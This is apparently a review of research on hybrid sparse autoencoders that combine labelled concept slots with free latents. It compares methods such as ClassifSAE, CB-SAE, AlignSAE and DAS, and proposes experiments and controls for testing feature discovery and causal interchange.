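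$$L = \lambda_1 L_{SAE} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f_{class}),\,\hat y\big) + \lambda_3 L_{rate}$$

Here f_class holds the strengths of the chosen latents, g is the classifier, and ŷ is the language model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The last term stops latents from being active on too many texts by penalizing all but the strongest 10% of a latent's activations in each batch. The remaining latents help with reconstruction during training, but the researchers set them to zero for the evaluation, so all the information behind the answer has to pass through the chosen latents, which act as the bottleneck.

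The evaluation of ClassifSAE covered four datasets and seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. Each method in the comparison produced 20 concepts. When reconstructions from ClassifSAE's chosen latents replaced the activations, the models gave the same answer as before in 96–98% of cases.

The researchers tested latents by deleting one at a time and running the rest of the language model. On texts where the latent had been active, deleting a ClassifSAE latent changed the answer in 10–18% of cases, compared with 2–16% for an ordinary top-k SAE. ClassifSAE had the larger effect on six of the seven models. Texts that activated the same ClassifSAE latent were also more similar in meaning. HI-Concept, a method that trains directly for causal effect, had a larger effect than ClassifSAE on six models, but its concepts were less coherent. It also took about 84 minutes to train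 on the largest model, compared with 14 for ClassifSAE, which doesn't run the language model during training.

ClassifSAE's latents influence the model's decisions, but the labels don't specify which concept each latent should represent. A researcher who wants a unit for a particular concept still needs labels for that concept.

### Comparing the four designs

Most of this evidence comes from systems that recognize, describe or generate images, and only ClassifSAE's experiments involve no images. The work on all four designs includes some test of how edits affect a model, but none of it reports interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs with known answers, so the results are not directly comparable with those for DAS.

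| Design | Source of labels | What stays frozen | Free latents | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SAE | CLIP's ratings for a list of concept names | The vision model and the retained SAE latents | Yes, 30,000 from the original SAE | Yes: set one unit to a high strength and compare the output with its concept |
| Concept-SAE | A vision-language model for presence and a segmentation model for location | The image classifier, and each concept module once trained | Yes, 36 | Yes: edit concept scores on misclassified images |
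| Decoder-only supervised SAE | Concepts that the researchers wrote into the prompts | The text encoder and image generator | No | Yes: swap, remove or insert concepts and inspect the images |
| ClassifSAE | The language model's own answers | The language model | Yes, but set to zero for evaluation | Yes: delete one latent and count changed answers |

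## Testing whether the unlabelled part still discovers features

Only the free latents of a hybrid dictionary can find concepts that nobody labelled. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether they still do so after supervised training. One could test this by leaving some known concepts out of the training labels and checking whether the free latents recover them as well as an ordinary SAE does. Ordinary SAEs differ a lot from one training run to the next, so a fair comparison needs several dictionaries of each kind.

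### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are most useful for discovery, meaning finding concepts that are not known in advance. Simple methods have often beaten SAEs at tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic. In one evaluation the paper cites, covering 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. This makes sense, because the latents are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information than they do.

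In other tasks, a researcher asks which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. A classifier is useful only once the researcher has a list of candidate concepts, which an SAE supplies. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, as long as the researcher could not have named it in advance.

Critics reply that SAEs often miss the concepts people need. For example, the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues trained lacked 27–45% of the listed concepts. These gaps don't refute Peng and colleagues, since a tool can turn up useful surprises without finding everything. But an SAE that misses a third of the concepts on a list probably also misses many that nobody has listed, so failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

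If Peng and colleagues are right, damage to the free latents would be a serious drawback. Linear classifiers and DAS are alternatives to the labelled slots that need less compute, but they cannot discover unlabelled features as the free latents can.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, show what discovery can look like in practice. They took pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other and ranked an SAE's latents by how well each separated the two:

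$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\lvert q - 0.5\rvert$$

Here q is the share of photo pairs, with one photo from each subspecies, in which the latent is stronger for the first subspecies. If q is 95%, the selectivity is 0.9. Highly ranked latents matched traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. Beattie and colleagues chose known traits because nobody can check a new finding against existing labels, and they leave the search for new traits to future work. For the same reason, tests of hybrid dictionaries have to rely on rediscovering known features.

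### Four checks

A hybrid *preserves discovery* if its free latents recover real, unlabelled concepts about as well as an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents and the same average number active. Let H be a set of such concepts and r_c the score of the latent that best matches concept c. The difference to measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}\big(r_c^{\text{free latents}} - r_c^{\text{ordinary SAE}}\big)$$

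Discovery is preserved if Δ is within a margin of zero that the researcher sets in advance. Only the withheld-concept check measures Δ directly, but the other checks can reveal related damage.

| Check | What failure looks like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at fixed sparsity | The hybrid has a clearly higher error with the same number of active latents | Low error doesn't guarantee that latents match concepts |
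| Recovery of withheld concepts | Free latents match the hidden concepts less well than an ordinary SAE's latents do | It covers only concepts the researcher already knows |
| Agreement across random seeds | The hybrid shares fewer latents with an ordinary SAE than two ordinary SAEs share with each other | A different latent may be just as useful |
| Interpretability of free latents alone | Fewer free latents have a description that predicts when they are active | Clear latents may all represent the same few concepts |

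**Reconstruction** is the easiest to measure and the least informative. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet activations, then looked for latents that matched labelled objects in ADE20K, another photo collection. A standard SAE left 17% of the variance in the ImageNet activations unexplained and had a good latent for 26% of the object classes. A Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, left 59% unexplained but had a good latent for about 40% of the classes. The comparison did not hold sparsity fixed, since the two had about 6.5 and 379 active latents per image patch, but it still shows that a dictionary with a much higher error can recover more concepts.

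A somewhat higher error may be a side effect of successful supervision. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring each latent to represent a single concept can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and error, and can make it worse. In their toy model, each concept adds a vector of length one at right angles to the others. If inputs contain five concepts on average and three single-concept latents are active, the squared error is 5 − 3 = 2. If two concepts always occur together, one merged latent can represent both, so three latents cover four concepts and the error falls to 1. A hybrid that separates such a pair may therefore reconstruct less well without losing any concept.

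Some added constraints don't raise the error. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attached a small SAE to each latent of a larger one, so that "marriage" could have more specific latents such as "divorce" and "engagement" beneath it. On Gemma 2-2B, this reduced the error and kept or improved interpretability without labels. However, the method added 16 or 64 latents beneath each top-level one, so part of the benefit may come from the larger dictionary.

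**Recovery of withheld concepts** requires hiding the labels but keeping the examples in the training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a related test that removes the examples themselves. The researchers left all photos of one class, tench (a fish), out of SAE training and found little effect on concept learning overall. This test helps to show whether an SAE can represent something it has never seen, whereas the more likely case for a hybrid is a concept that is common in the data but unlabelled.

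The result also depends on how the researcher matches latents to concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with concepts that people had marked in images. Matching each concept to several latents consistently worked better than matching it to one. A hidden concept that the hybrid has split among three latents could therefore look lost when it isn't. Reporting both the best single latent and the best small group would distinguish splitting from loss. Klotz and colleagues also found that enlarging a dictionary can make its latents match human concepts less well, which is another reason to compare dictionaries of equal size.

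To score interpretability, researchers usually have a language model describe what activates a latent, then test how well a model can use that description to predict which new passages will activate it. They should leave out the concept slots and any free latents that repeat a labelled concept, since leakage could otherwise improve the score.

An average score can also hide a loss of usable latents. Kulkarni and colleagues compared a top-k SAE in which 81% of latents never activated with a Matryoshka SAE in which only four were inactive. The top-k SAE still had slightly higher average interpretability (0.162 compared with 0.154). Counting the latents above a fixed score avoids this problem. The scores are also imperfect. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any good measure of concept mixing should meet, and no widely used measure clearly met them. The score based on a language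 model's descriptions did worse than much simpler measures.

### Why two ordinary SAEs disagree

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. Only the seed differed.

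They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

Supervision may therefore have changed nothing even if 58% of a hybrid's free latents have no counterpart in an ordinary SAE. The expected overlap also varies with the setup, so each test of a hybrid needs its own baseline. The overlap was only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the ℓ1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement.

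That baseline requires at least two ordinary SAEs and two hybrids. Suppose two ordinary SAEs share 42% of their latents, two hybrids also share 42% of their free latents, and a hybrid and an ordinary SAE share 30%. Then supervision has produced a different but equally reproducible set of latents. If the two hybrids instead share only 30%, supervision has made the free latents less reproducible. Neither result shows that the hybrid finds fewer real concepts.

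Unshared latents are often meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. A single ordinary SAE is therefore an incomplete standard for judging a hybrid, which could miss some of that SAE's latents while finding others of equal value.

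When a hybrid starts from a finished SAE, its free latents may resemble the original ones simply because the second stage of training is short. A better baseline is a copy of the same SAE trained for equally long on the same text without labels.

### A withheld-concept experiment

Suppose a researcher has labels for 20 concepts that a linear classifier can read from the activations. Every dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on each input, and trains on the same text. A hybrid has 15 labelled slots and 16,369 free latents, and the other five concepts stay hidden. The experiment could run as follows:

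1. Divide the concepts into four groups of five, and train a separate hybrid with each group hidden.
2. Repeat this with five seeds, which gives 20 hybrids. Train five ordinary SAEs with the same seeds and compare them with all four groups, since they use no labels.
3. Choose the weight λ and all other settings using only the 15 labelled concepts.
4. For each hidden concept, choose the best free latent on one set of texts and score it on another. Do the same for the ordinary SAE.
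5. Subtract the ordinary SAE's score from the hybrid's score for the same concept and seed.

A suitable score is *average precision*, which is 1 if the latent activates more strongly on every text with the concept than on any text without it. The experiment yields 100 comparisons, one for each combination of concept and seed.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because a researcher who tunes the hybrid on the hidden concepts has indirectly supervised them. Beattie and colleagues trained their SAEs without concept labels but used the labels of ADE20K's training images to choose which SAE to report. Their recovery scores may therefore be slightly higher than a search without any labels would achieve.

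Suppose the ordinary SAEs score 0.60 on average, and the researcher has decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 is acceptable. In one possible result, the average differences for the five seeds are −0.11, −0.10, −0.11, −0.09 and −0.09. Their mean is −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to −0.09. The whole interval is below −0.05, so discovery has suffered.

| Hybrid's average score | Difference from ordinary SAE (95% interval) | Conclusion |
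|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 (−0.02 to +0.01) | Discovery kept |
| 0.50 | −0.10 (−0.11 to −0.09) | Discovery lost |
| 0.68 | +0.08 (+0.06 to +0.10) | Discovery improved |
| 0.57 | −0.03 (−0.12 to +0.06) | Undecided, more seeds needed |

In the undecided result, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be as large as 0.12, so it would be wrong to report that discovery was preserved. The intervals also reflect only the variation between seeds. Twenty concepts are a small sample, and the result could differ for others.

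The average may hide a drop that affects only some concepts. If two of the five hidden concepts are closely related to labelled ones and drop by 0.25 each, while the other three don't change, the average difference is again −0.10. AlignSAE's decorrelation loss could plausibly cause this pattern. If a free latent for "French-speaking" has a correlation of 0.8 with the slot for "in France", the squared correlation adds 0.64 to the penalty, whereas a latent with a correlation of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes training to weaken the "French-speaking" latent, even though it represents a separate concept. The researcher should report related and unrelated concepts separately.

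Supervision could also help by reducing feature occlusion. If the slots represent the strong labelled concepts, the free latents might represent weaker concepts that the strong ones had hidden.

Sometimes the best match for a hidden concept will be a labelled slot. This should count as a failure of discovery, because someone searching the free latents would not find the concept.

### What published hybrids have measured

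CB-SAE comes closest to testing discovery, because Kulkarni and colleagues score its unlabelled latents separately. But they selected those latents using similar scores and then froze them, so the result cannot show whether supervised training damages free latents. An easy way to test the pruning would be to remove a few concepts from the list used for scoring, prune the SAE as before, and check whether it still has latents for those concepts.

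Yang and colleagues give the free latents in AlignSAE a more modest purpose: to preserve reconstruction and capture variation that the slots leave out. The first training stage made these latents sparser and less redundant, but latents with these properties can still miss a concept.

G-SAE offers some indirect evidence that partial supervision preserves feature discovery, since about 99.9% of its latents are unlabelled and Härle and colleagues found it comparable overall to an ordinary SAE. Their tests could still miss damage to concepts closely related to the labels. No published hybrid appears to have been given a withheld-concept test, so the claim has not been tested directly.

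### How few labels are enough

Using fewer labels saves work and might also leave the free latents less disturbed. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* reports success with very few. The experiment trained a small autoencoder to reproduce colors, each given as three numbers for red, green and blue. The color passes through a middle layer of four or five units, whose values z the network rescales to a vector of length one. In the simplest version, the loss is

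$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_{sep}}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100} + \lambda_{red}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}}(1-z_i\cdot v)$$

where x is the color, x̂ its reconstruction, B the number of colors in a batch, and v a direction chosen in advance for red. The middle term spreads the colors out. Because of the high exponent, it affects only colors that are very close together. A pair with similarity 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair with similarity 0.9 adds almost nothing. The last term pulls labelled examples of red towards v, and the other colors can arrange themselves freely.

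The researchers labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%, and deliberately made the labels noisy. All 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement. In the model they chose to study closely, removing the component along v raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network outputs middle gray instead. The errors for lime, cyan and purple did not measurably change.

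Permanently deleting the weights for red's dimension was less selective and also damaged cyan, because training had not prevented the network from using that dimension for other colors. The researchers fixed this by adding loss terms that push all colors away from the reserved dimension. These terms need no labels, but deletion worked less consistently across runs than temporary removal.

The network could still reproduce the unlabelled colors, but this is weak evidence that the unlabelled part discovers features. The middle layer has more units than the input has numbers, so space for concepts is much less limited than in a language model. The researchers also did not test whether individual units or directions represented those colors.

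Hybrid dictionaries may also need more labels than Sparse Concept Anchoring. Sparse Concept Anchoring shapes the model during training, so the network can learn to represent a concept such as red wherever the labels specify, whereas a hybrid dictionary has to find where a finished model already represents it.

It is also unclear how many labels a larger dataset would need. If only the absolute number matters, 83 might still be enough. But if the share matters, labelling the same 0.09% of the 8 billion tokens used to train Paulo and Belrose's SAEs would require about 7 million labelled tokens. The researchers expect the required share to rise for concepts with a more complex geometry. For hybrid dictionaries, one could repeat the withheld-concept experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples per concept and measure both the accuracy of the slots and the recovery of the withheld concepts.

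## Testing whether a supervised latent finds the model's own variable

A concept slot that detects its concept in every test sentence may still have little to do with how the model works. Training can attach the slot to a correlated variable, a direction the model ignores, or a pathway the model uses only during the experiment. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but they have run few of the tests on the published hybrids.

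### Predicting, steering and swapping

Three tests support increasingly strong claims about a supervised latent. A latent *predicts* a label if its value separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. It *steers* the model if adding its direction to the model's activation changes the output as intended. It passes an *interchange* test if copying its value from a source input to a base input changes the answers that depend on the variable and leaves the others unchanged. Only the interchange test shows that the latent holds the variable in the form the model uses.

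When concepts are correlated, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Yang and colleagues give employer and city of work as an example, and their list of companies includes headquarters cities. Suppose a model stores a person's employer as +3 (Acme) or −3 (Bolt) on one axis and the city as +1 (Dallas) or −1 (Boston) on another, and answers questions about each from the matching axis. In the training data, everyone at Acme works in Dallas and everyone at Bolt works in Boston, so every activation is (3, 1) or (−3, −1). One latent labelled "works in Boston" can reconstruct all of them perfectly, with an offset of (3, 1), a direction of (−6, −2), and a strength of 1 for people in Boston and 0 for everyone else.

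This latent predicts the city without error. Adding its direction to the activation for someone in Dallas gives (−3, −1), and the model outputs "Boston", so steering works too. An interchange test copies the latent's strength from a Boston source, which produces the same vector. But the test also checks whether the person's employer stays the same, and the model now outputs "Bolt" instead of "Acme". On pairs like this one, the latent scores 100% for changing the city and 0% for preserving the employer.

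A latent with the direction (0, −2) would predict the city equally well and pass both halves of the test. More labels of the same kind would not lead training to it, because the two attributes never differ in the data. Adding a few people who work away from headquarters would help, as would adding swap pairs with questions about the employer.

### Whether supervision creates the alignment

The main objection to concept slots is that the label loss rewards a one-to-one match between slots and concepts, so finding that match after training reveals little about the model. Yang and colleagues accept this point and call AlignSAE's mapping "a product of the supervised training objective".

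A slot could learn random labels for several hundred sentences. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and a linear unit with an offset can divide any 769 such vectors into any two groups, barring coincidences such as three vectors on one line. Testing on new inputs rules out this kind of memorization, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier still predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, on sentences outside its training set. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence but keep much of the information about which words it contains. The paper also cites work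 that found apparently interpretable SAE latents in random transformers. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to find regions that responded to human emotions.

The objection has two good replies. First, training never changes the frozen model, so a slot that is accurate on new inputs must draw on information already in the activation. Yang and colleagues claim little more than this for their slots. Second, a label loss cannot create an effect on the model's output, because it never involves running the model. If a slot trained only on labels passes an interchange test on new inputs, that is therefore independent evidence that the model uses the slot's direction. Passing the test is weaker evidence for a latent trained on swaps, because it was trained to produce that result.

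The objection therefore holds against the claim that a model has a separate unit for each relation, but not against the claim that a particular direction carries a relation and affects the answer. Even an interchange test cannot show that the direction is the only one that does so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test.

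### Swaps through directions the model does not normally use

A swap can also succeed by creating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and shows it in a tiny network. The network turns a number x into three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns x. The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

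Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so a successful swap should output 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The second swap works even though it doesn't change the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and because the swap moves the first unit and the dormant unit together, that difference pushes the dormant unit to 2. DAS trains only on the output, so its loss doesn't favor either direction.

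Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in the *MLP* of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP expands the activation to 3,072 hidden units and then compresses it to 768 numbers. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so the hidden units have many disconnected directions. For each swap, they measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name it removed and how often the model switched to the other name. A percentage above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

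| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation doesn't weaken the preference, so the MLP doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Swapping activations along one direction inside it still removes nearly half the preference, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

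Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider these cases ordinary in distributed representations, since activations can lie partly along directions that later weights ignore. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the third unit in the tiny network would fail it. That unit's connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and with this shorter vector the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

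However, this calculation doesn't rescale the connected part to length one, which a swap along a direction requires. With that correction, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction. The test therefore doesn't wrongly reject the third unit, but it also can't detect the illusion in this network.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect in GPT-2. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 solves the task about 92% of the time and their own work often reaches much higher accuracies. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without switching the answer on its own. The two groups agree about the algebra. For someone trying to locate a variable, the result for the whole MLP matters most, because a block that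 doesn't normally carry the signal is the wrong place to look for the variable.

In a hybrid dictionary, the reconstruction and sparsity terms give some protection against a misleading latent. For positive x, one latent along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reconstructs every activation of the tiny network with a strength of 1.41x, and swapping it gives the right output. A latent along the misleading direction can also pass the swap test with perfect reconstruction, but only if a free latent cancels the unwanted activity in the dormant unit. The two strengths then add up to 1.93x, so the sparsity penalty, which DAS lacks, favors the single latent. The protection is weaker when the sparsity weight is small, and a large weight on the swap loss could still allow a misleading latent with imperfect reconstruction.

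Slots trained only on labels are less exposed to this problem. The reconstruction loss fits their directions, so they tend to align with directions along which activations vary. They are more likely to end up on a correlated or disconnected direction, and a swap would reveal either one.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any hypothesis

DAS can only rotate the activation before it swaps coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes an arbitrary invertible map. They proved that some map then gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy for any algorithm that solves the task, whether or not the network works that way. The theorem has five conditions:

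- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at every layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The proof works because an activation still identifies its input exactly. A complicated enough map can therefore act like a lookup table, matching each combination of base and source to an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

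The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task, with the order of the names as the variable. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted that model almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

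This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may learn part of the task too. A simpler and more revealing test used sentences with names that did not occur in training, and the nonlinear map's accuracy on them was low.

The theorem doesn't apply to a hybrid dictionary with a small block of swapped latents. A swap can move the activation only along those latents' directions, and each latent's strength depends on only one of the two activations, through a single linear step and a ReLU, so the dictionary cannot store a separate answer for every combination of base and source. The risk of memorization grows with the number of swapped latents. If 500 latents each respond to one city's name, training can choose their directions so that each name produces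 whatever answer it has in the training data. Testing on new cities would expose this. The nonlinear extensions of DAS, which scored higher than DAS on the country variable, need such a test even more.

### AxBench and simple supervised baselines

A researcher who has labels for a concept can compute a single vector for it, so training a whole dictionary has to bring enough benefit to be worth the extra work. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this comparison. It covers 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers of each model. Each concept has a training set of 144 texts, half with the concept and half without. A language model wrote the texts with the concept. The test set adds harder negatives that use a related word in another sense.

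The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model follows ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates the response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (u). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

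$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/u}$$

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The researchers choose the steering strength using half of the instructions and score the method on the other half.

The supervised baselines differ mainly in how they find their direction. One is a linear probe. Another, *difference in means*, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one vector w for both detection and steering. It computes a strength z = ReLU(h·w) for the activation h at each token, then adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the k largest strengths in the text. Training makes texts with the concept more likely when w is added this way, and penalizes all strengths outside the k largest. ReFT-r1 is close to a hybrid dictionary with a single latent and no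 reconstruction term.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the language model | 0.914 | not tested |

The probe detects concepts as well as any method but hardly steers the output, which is the clearest evidence here that a method can predict a label well and still have little effect on what the model does. Using the labels to choose an SAE latent greatly improves detection but not steering. Word counts detect concepts almost as well as the best methods, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found one of the model's internal variables.

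The comparison has some weaknesses. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of latents tend to be shallow, which probably lowers the SAEs' scores. For the smaller model, they had to use SAEs trained on a version without instruction tuning. AxBench also has no interchange test, so a high steering score doesn't show that a direction is the model's own variable.

SAEs have since steered models almost as well as prompting in the *Steering LLMs?* experiments that used labelled data to identify latents. In AxBench, picking the latent that best detected the concept did not help, so how researchers use the labels seems to matter a great deal. ReFT-r1's lead over the probe also suggests that a slot should learn detection and control together. Muratore and Mathis found something similar when they trained a subspace jointly with its controller.

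### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison between a hybrid and simpler methods could follow these steps:

1. **Use the same data.** Every method gets the same labels and the same base and source pairs, at the same layer and token position. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs in MIB for this reason.
2. **Match the number of directions.** For a variable with one slot, DAS, the probe and difference in means also get one direction. For a block of k latents, they get k.
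3. **Test on new entities and new phrasings.** A split by phrasing alone lets a method memorize the people or cities. MIB's private test set for the indirect object task uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data.
4. **Copy values from source inputs.** The source determines the size of the change, so no method can search for a favorable steering strength.
5. **Score the intended change and the side effects separately.** For city of work, the swaps should also include questions about the employer. Running the same edits on unrelated text shows whether they damage the model more generally.
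6. **Repeat everything on an untrained model.** The architecture stays the same but the weights are random.
7. **Repeat everything with shuffled labels.** Each entity gets a random value and keeps it throughout, so a method can succeed only by memorizing entities.

A researcher can run the same interchange test on the baselines as on the hybrid by scaling the probe or difference-in-means direction to length one and using it as U in the DAS swap formula. For a variable with more than two values, the researcher can use several differences between means and swap the subspace they span.

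Suppose a hybrid changes the target answer in 85% of swaps and preserves the other answers in 90%, while DAS scores 88% and 91%. The hybrid locates the variable nearly as well as DAS. But if a hybrid trained on a model with random weights reaches 80% and 85%, most of the result comes from the method rather than from anything the model has learned. If difference in means matches the hybrid, the slot doesn't improve localization, and the dictionary could be worth training only for its free latents.

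An untrained model has no sensible answers to preserve, so the researcher should compare its outputs after a swap with the causal model's answers, as Sutter and colleagues did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other easy controls, such as randomizing one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. For probes, comparing with a randomized network removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. A control with shuffled labels can matter as much, as the DAS results in *Whose Effect Is It?* showed.

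The published hybrids have taken only some of these steps.

| Hybrid | Test of control | Simpler method that also uses labels | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE | Adds a slot's direction at a chosen strength | Linear probe, on two-step questions only | Fluency and coherence of free text |
| G-SAE | Adds a slot's direction, scaled to the activation | Steering vectors from labelled examples | Text quality |
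| CB-SAE | Sets one unit to a high strength | Bottleneck without SAE latents | None for single edits |

None of the three tests copies a slot's value from a source input. AlignSAE comes closest to the protocol, because success requires a specific fact and the test includes new phrasings. But Yang and colleagues trained its slots on questions about all 1,000 people, so the test included no new people. None of the three papers appears to report a control with an untrained model or shuffled labels. AlignSAE would be the easiest place to start, since GPT-2 is small and the questions, labels and correct answers already exist.
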